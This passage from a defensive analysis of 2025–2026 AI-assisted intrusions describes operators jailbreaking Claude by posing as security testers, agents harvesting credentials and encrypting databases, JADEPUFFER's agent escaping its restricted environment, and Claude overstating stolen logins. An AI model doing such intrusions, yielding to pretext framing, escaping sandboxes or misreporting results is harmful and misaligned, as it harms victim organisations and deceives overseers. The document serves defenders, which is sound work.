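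The group connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools through a program that broke the attack into small tasks. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, tested stolen logins and sorted the data it took. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and using it to get in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the exploitation. People also chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen logins to move further into a network, and decided which data to keep.

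The campaign needed reachable services with flaws, logins stored in configurations, and internal systems that accepted those logins. The published account doesn't describe a domain takeover, and an espionage group has no need to encrypt a network. The group also needed Claude to follow its instructions, so its operators claimed to be security company employees running defensive tests.

Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. Somebody therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a similar mistake in a laboratory test when it carried on as if it had found credentials. Anthropic's report names no victims and gives no technical traces that outsiders could check. Anthropic could observe the group's use of Claude closely, but it has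 an interest in how people see its models and safeguards.

By autumn 2026 this way of working had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026 by spies, criminals and a lone political activist. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, stole logins for a North African government agency's VPN device, took over the agency's central account server and copied its full credential database. The Conti manual and The Gentlemen's chats describe much the same steps. A human made each targeting decision, while AI ran commands, collected logins and moved through networks.

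Other attackers didn't need control of a Windows domain. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money, searched mobile apps and code repositories for passwords and access tokens. A token shows a cloud service that a user has already logged in, so a thief may be able to use one without passing a second login check. One affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Another intrusion went from one developer's token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

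People still made the decisions they cared about most, including whom to attack and how to profit. Anthropic also found that more AI autonomy did not necessarily mean more harm, since a human had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

Criminals have also used agents in a ransomware attack on a company network. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, from Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack that would normally take human operators about two weeks. SC Media's *Human attacker uses AI agents to breach enterprise network* reports that it took under ten hours. The attacker got in through a publicly reachable programming interface and did not need a previously unknown flaw.

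The two-week comparison probably overstates the gain, since a Conti crew encrypted a whole domain within 32 hours in 2021 without AI agents. The main account of what the AI did also comes from the attacker, who described it to Unit 42 during ransom negotiations and might have exaggerated to seem harder to resist. Still, the attack did use more than 50 techniques at a pace that one person would find difficult to sustain.

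### PaperCut and other autumn campaigns

The strongest field evidence about AI agents and Active Directory comes from attacks on PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* reports that the program's maker issued emergency patches on 27 August 2026 for two flaws that attackers could combine to run code on a server. The attacker was active by 31 August.

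GreyNoise identified at least 440 compromised PaperCut servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker ran a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's Codex software and used publicly available attack tools. Starting from an empty workspace, the operation broke into its first real victim in just under four hours and obtained its first domain administrator account two hours later. The attacker tried to spare organisations in 28 countries, but the agents hit some of them anyway.

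According to SC Media, the attacker gained domain administrator access in at least 12 cases. If each was a different organisation, that is about 3% of the known victims. The other domains may have been harder to take over, or the attacker may never have tried or may have run out of time. But 12 domains is a serious result for one campaign, and an attacker who can try hundreds of networks with little effort doesn't need a high success rate.

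Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* traced the activity to a server where the operator had exposed the working files. The files record completed work, obstacles, ideas to test next and several waves of retries after code changes. They also record interruptions by the user, so a person was at least occasionally involved. This operation responded to failure much more systematically than the FortiGate attacker had in the winter.

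The campaign needed an internet-facing print server that lacked a patch released only days earlier. A company that installs security updates once a month would have been too slow, but it could still have kept the server off the internet and restricted what an intruder could reach from it.

Several other cases from 2026 show how little time or money an attack can take:

- The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider. The attacker accessed subscriber records and planted hidden remote-control scripts on three servers within 13 minutes.
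- Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports allegations that one person breached more than 100 companies' websites. Researchers put the cost at about $5,000, or no more than $50 per company.
- Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.
- Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that a novice breached 14 companies but left obvious holes in the work.

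The novice's case is relevant to the old claim that a beginner could take over a large company with the Conti manual, because an agent can supply some of the help that Conti's recruits got from team leads and colleagues. But a breach can be anything from a copied customer list to control of every machine, so the count of 14 breached companies doesn't show how many domains the novice captured.

### JADEPUFFER and the case for an autonomous attack

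*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the cloud-security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator.

The agent got in through a flaw in Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications. The flaw lets outsiders run code on an unpatched server without logging in, and CISA had listed it in May 2025 as exploited. The agent searched the server for passwords, cloud logins and keys to AI services. It also got into a storage service that still used its default password.

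The main target was a separate database server connected to the internet. The agent logged in with the database's most powerful account, encrypted 1,342 records holding the settings of other programs, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases.

In the best-known episode, before the encryption, the agent created an administrator account for itself but couldn't log in with it. After 31 seconds, it deleted the account and created a working one in a different way. Clark argues that a person would need much longer to find the cause and write a fix. The attack code was also full of explanations of its purpose, which people seldom write in code they will use once. This is convincing evidence that a model wrote and corrected the code during the attack.

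The evidence that the agent ran the entire operation is weaker. Clark could not see the instructions the operator had given it, and Sysdig does not know where the database password came from. If the operator supplied the password, a person did what may have been the hardest part of the attack.

The Langflow server may also have been a decoy that Sysdig ran to study attackers, although Clark doesn't say so. Clark writes that the agent saved one stolen file "inside the jail", where the system logged it as a captured artifact, and that the agent reacted to text planted on the target. After Sysdig published its findings, the operator got back into the same server through the same flaw. If the server was a decoy, its flaws were bait, and exploiting them was like succeeding in a practice lab. Clark describes the database server, however, as a real victim's production system.

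The attack was badly flawed as extortion. The agent displayed the encryption key once but never stored or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. According to a comment in the code, the agent had copied the data elsewhere before deleting it, but Sysdig found no evidence of this. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example in Bitcoin's documentation, but it also belongs to an active wallet. Either the operator controls that wallet, or the model repeated an address from its training data and any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

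When the operator returned in July, the agent had an encryption program built to target AI models and training data. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the agent tried and failed to download the program, and within about five and a half minutes had built a way out of its restricted environment to the underlying machine. This worked because the server exposed a control interface that gives anyone who can reach it full control of the machine. Clark treats the episode as further evidence of adaptation. But the published account does not give the number of encrypted files, and it is unclear what the agent could have copied to the machine if the download had failed.

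ManageEngine points out that Sysdig has documented only two sessions and has not said how many victims there were. However, Hugging Face has also reported an autonomous attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion into its production systems, which host AI models and data sets. The company says an autonomous agent system carried out the intrusion "end to end" and reached some internal data sets and service credentials. This makes it harder to argue that such attacks happen only to decoys.

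### What the AI cases share with the Conti manual

The table compares the conditions in the published analyses of the manual with those in the AI cases.

| Condition | Conti manual | AI cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A login that works from the internet | Needed, but usually supplied by others in the crew | FortiGate devices, a government agency's VPN |
| A known flaw without a patch | EternalBlue, PrintNightmare, Zerologon | Langflow and PaperCut |
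| Passwords stored where an intruder can read them | Files, browsers and mailboxes | Firewall configurations, code and mobile apps |
| A service account with a guessable password | Kerberoasting | None of the accounts reports this against a victim |
| Rights on a domain controller | Needed to copy all password hashes | The same, in the FortiGate campaign |
| Administrator rights over most machines | Needed to encrypt the network | JADEPUFFER needed only the database and its server |
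| Backups within reach | Storage devices | Backup servers in the FortiGate campaign |
| Cloud keys and access tokens | Absent | Central for the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates |
| Exposed AI software and AI keys | Absent | JADEPUFFER's way in, and something it tried to steal |
| Access to an AI model | Not needed | Needed in every case |

The overlap is greatest in how intruders get in and find credentials. Anthropic's list from its own cases includes stolen credentials, unpatched edge devices, exposed services, phishing and attacks on website databases, and Anthropic notes that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. JADEPUFFER attacked different products than Conti's affiliates did, but it also relied on old flaws, default passwords and an account that had too many privileges and was too easy to reach.

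Investigators' summaries of the real intrusions don't mention Kerberoasting, which is surprising because agents used it constantly in the labs. The names of some of Sophos' detections do suggest that the AI-built toolkit included it. Real attackers may have found readable passwords first, or investigators may have left it out. Ostrel still has reason to change the 2017 password.

Cloud keys and AI services extend the problem beyond Active Directory. Suppose somebody at Ostrel sets up an AI assistant on a spare server and stores the company's cloud keys there. An intruder who takes over that server can reach the cloud data even if Ingrid has fixed every fault in the Windows domain. Ostrel could use familiar remedies, such as patching the server, keeping it off the internet and giving it only the keys it needs.

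An attacker who relies on AI also depends on something outside the victim's network. When Anthropic bans an account, the attacker has to find another model, which slows some people down. But the PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model, and criminals also steal other customers' keys. Anthropic found that one attacker had used a victim's AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Blocking accounts therefore seems to work more like blocking Cobalt Strike, a tool attackers can replace, than like removing a condition they need in the victim's network.

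### An attacker who could not adapt and an agent that could

The FortiGate attacker gave up when a plan failed, while JADEPUFFER's agent repaired its mistakes in seconds. These were different kinds of failure, so the two cases don't necessarily conflict on whether hardening will stop attackers who use AI.

In the 31-second episode, the agent already controlled the database, and the victim's defences played no part in the failure. The agent had probably stored a faulty password record, which it then replaced with a good one. The FortiGate attacker faced patched services and closed ports, and better code would not have helped without another way in.

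Suppose, using invented numbers, that a route is open in 30% of networks and an attacker carries it out correctly 40% of the time when it is open. The attacker succeeds in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of networks. An agent that corrects its mistakes and carries the route out correctly 95% of the time succeeds in 28.5%. Even perfect skill cannot raise the result above 30%, because the route is closed in the other networks. If defenders close it in more networks, so that it is open in only 5%, the skilled agent succeeds in less than 5%.

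That limit applies to a single route, and an agent that switches methods can try others. JADEPUFFER is one small example. The agent tried to forge a login to the service that held the settings, using the published default for a secret key that many installations never change. This victim had changed the key, so the forgery failed, but the agent still got in because its access to the database let it create an administrator account directly.

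In a case from Anthropic's autumn 2026 report, by contrast, a Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to obtain an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. The same person had attacked about 30 AI companies in four days by repeating a successful method with small changes, so they didn't obviously lack persistence or skill. Anthropic doesn't explain what blocked each attempt, and it is describing the protection of its own product. This is only one case, but it suggests that intruders can run out of alternative methods.

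The attackers also used AI differently. The FortiGate attacker got a plan from the AI, tried it, and, when it failed, had to understand the failure well enough to ask a useful question. JADEPUFFER's agent apparently received error messages directly and could act on them at once. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that orchestration, more than technical skill, separated high-risk from low-risk attackers. This agrees with the laboratory result that agents did much better when a program supplied playbooks and decided when to change routes.

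The FortiGate attacker's habit of moving on from hard networks is also weaker evidence of inability than it looks. With access to hundreds of other devices, even an expert might prefer an easy network to a hard one. The notes about failed attempts are better evidence, since they show that the attacker did try. A company that a crew has chosen for its revenue can't count on the crew giving up as quickly.

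### The attackers who get caught

Many of the best-documented attackers were careless. The people behind the FortiGate and PaperCut campaigns left their working files exposed, and the toolkit's developer set off Sophos' alarms. Anthropic learned of its cases because the attackers used a service it monitors. If the Langflow server was a decoy, JADEPUFFER's operator attacked a machine that was recording the attack.

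A competent crew could run an open-weight model on its own computers and delete its files afterwards. Investigators might find only stolen logins, ordinary administrative tools and a short interval before encryption, as in many Conti cases, and never learn that an agent had been involved. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent poor planning, broken extortion schemes and attackers who can't adapt. They may also overrepresent unusual autonomy, because companies publish what seems new. Anthropic describes its examples as the most notable and novel it has found.

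These failures also become outdated quickly. The FortiGate campaign ended in February 2026, two months before AISI reported that a model had taken over its simulated corporate network for the first time. None of the intrusions in Anthropic's autumn report involved its stronger Fable or Mythos models. Newer models would probably have helped the FortiGate attacker most with the tasks AWS singles out, such as preparing exploits and diagnosing failed attempts.

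Better models can't exploit a flaw that a company has patched, but they may find new ones. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose agents continuously searched the software of network devices for flaws. One workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The lone activist used AI to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and used that attack to break into at least four sites.

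Patching promptly would not have protected those four sites. If unknown flaws in VPN gateways also become easy to find, companies will have to assume that intruders will sometimes get past the gateway, even one that requires a second factor, so protections inside the network will matter more.
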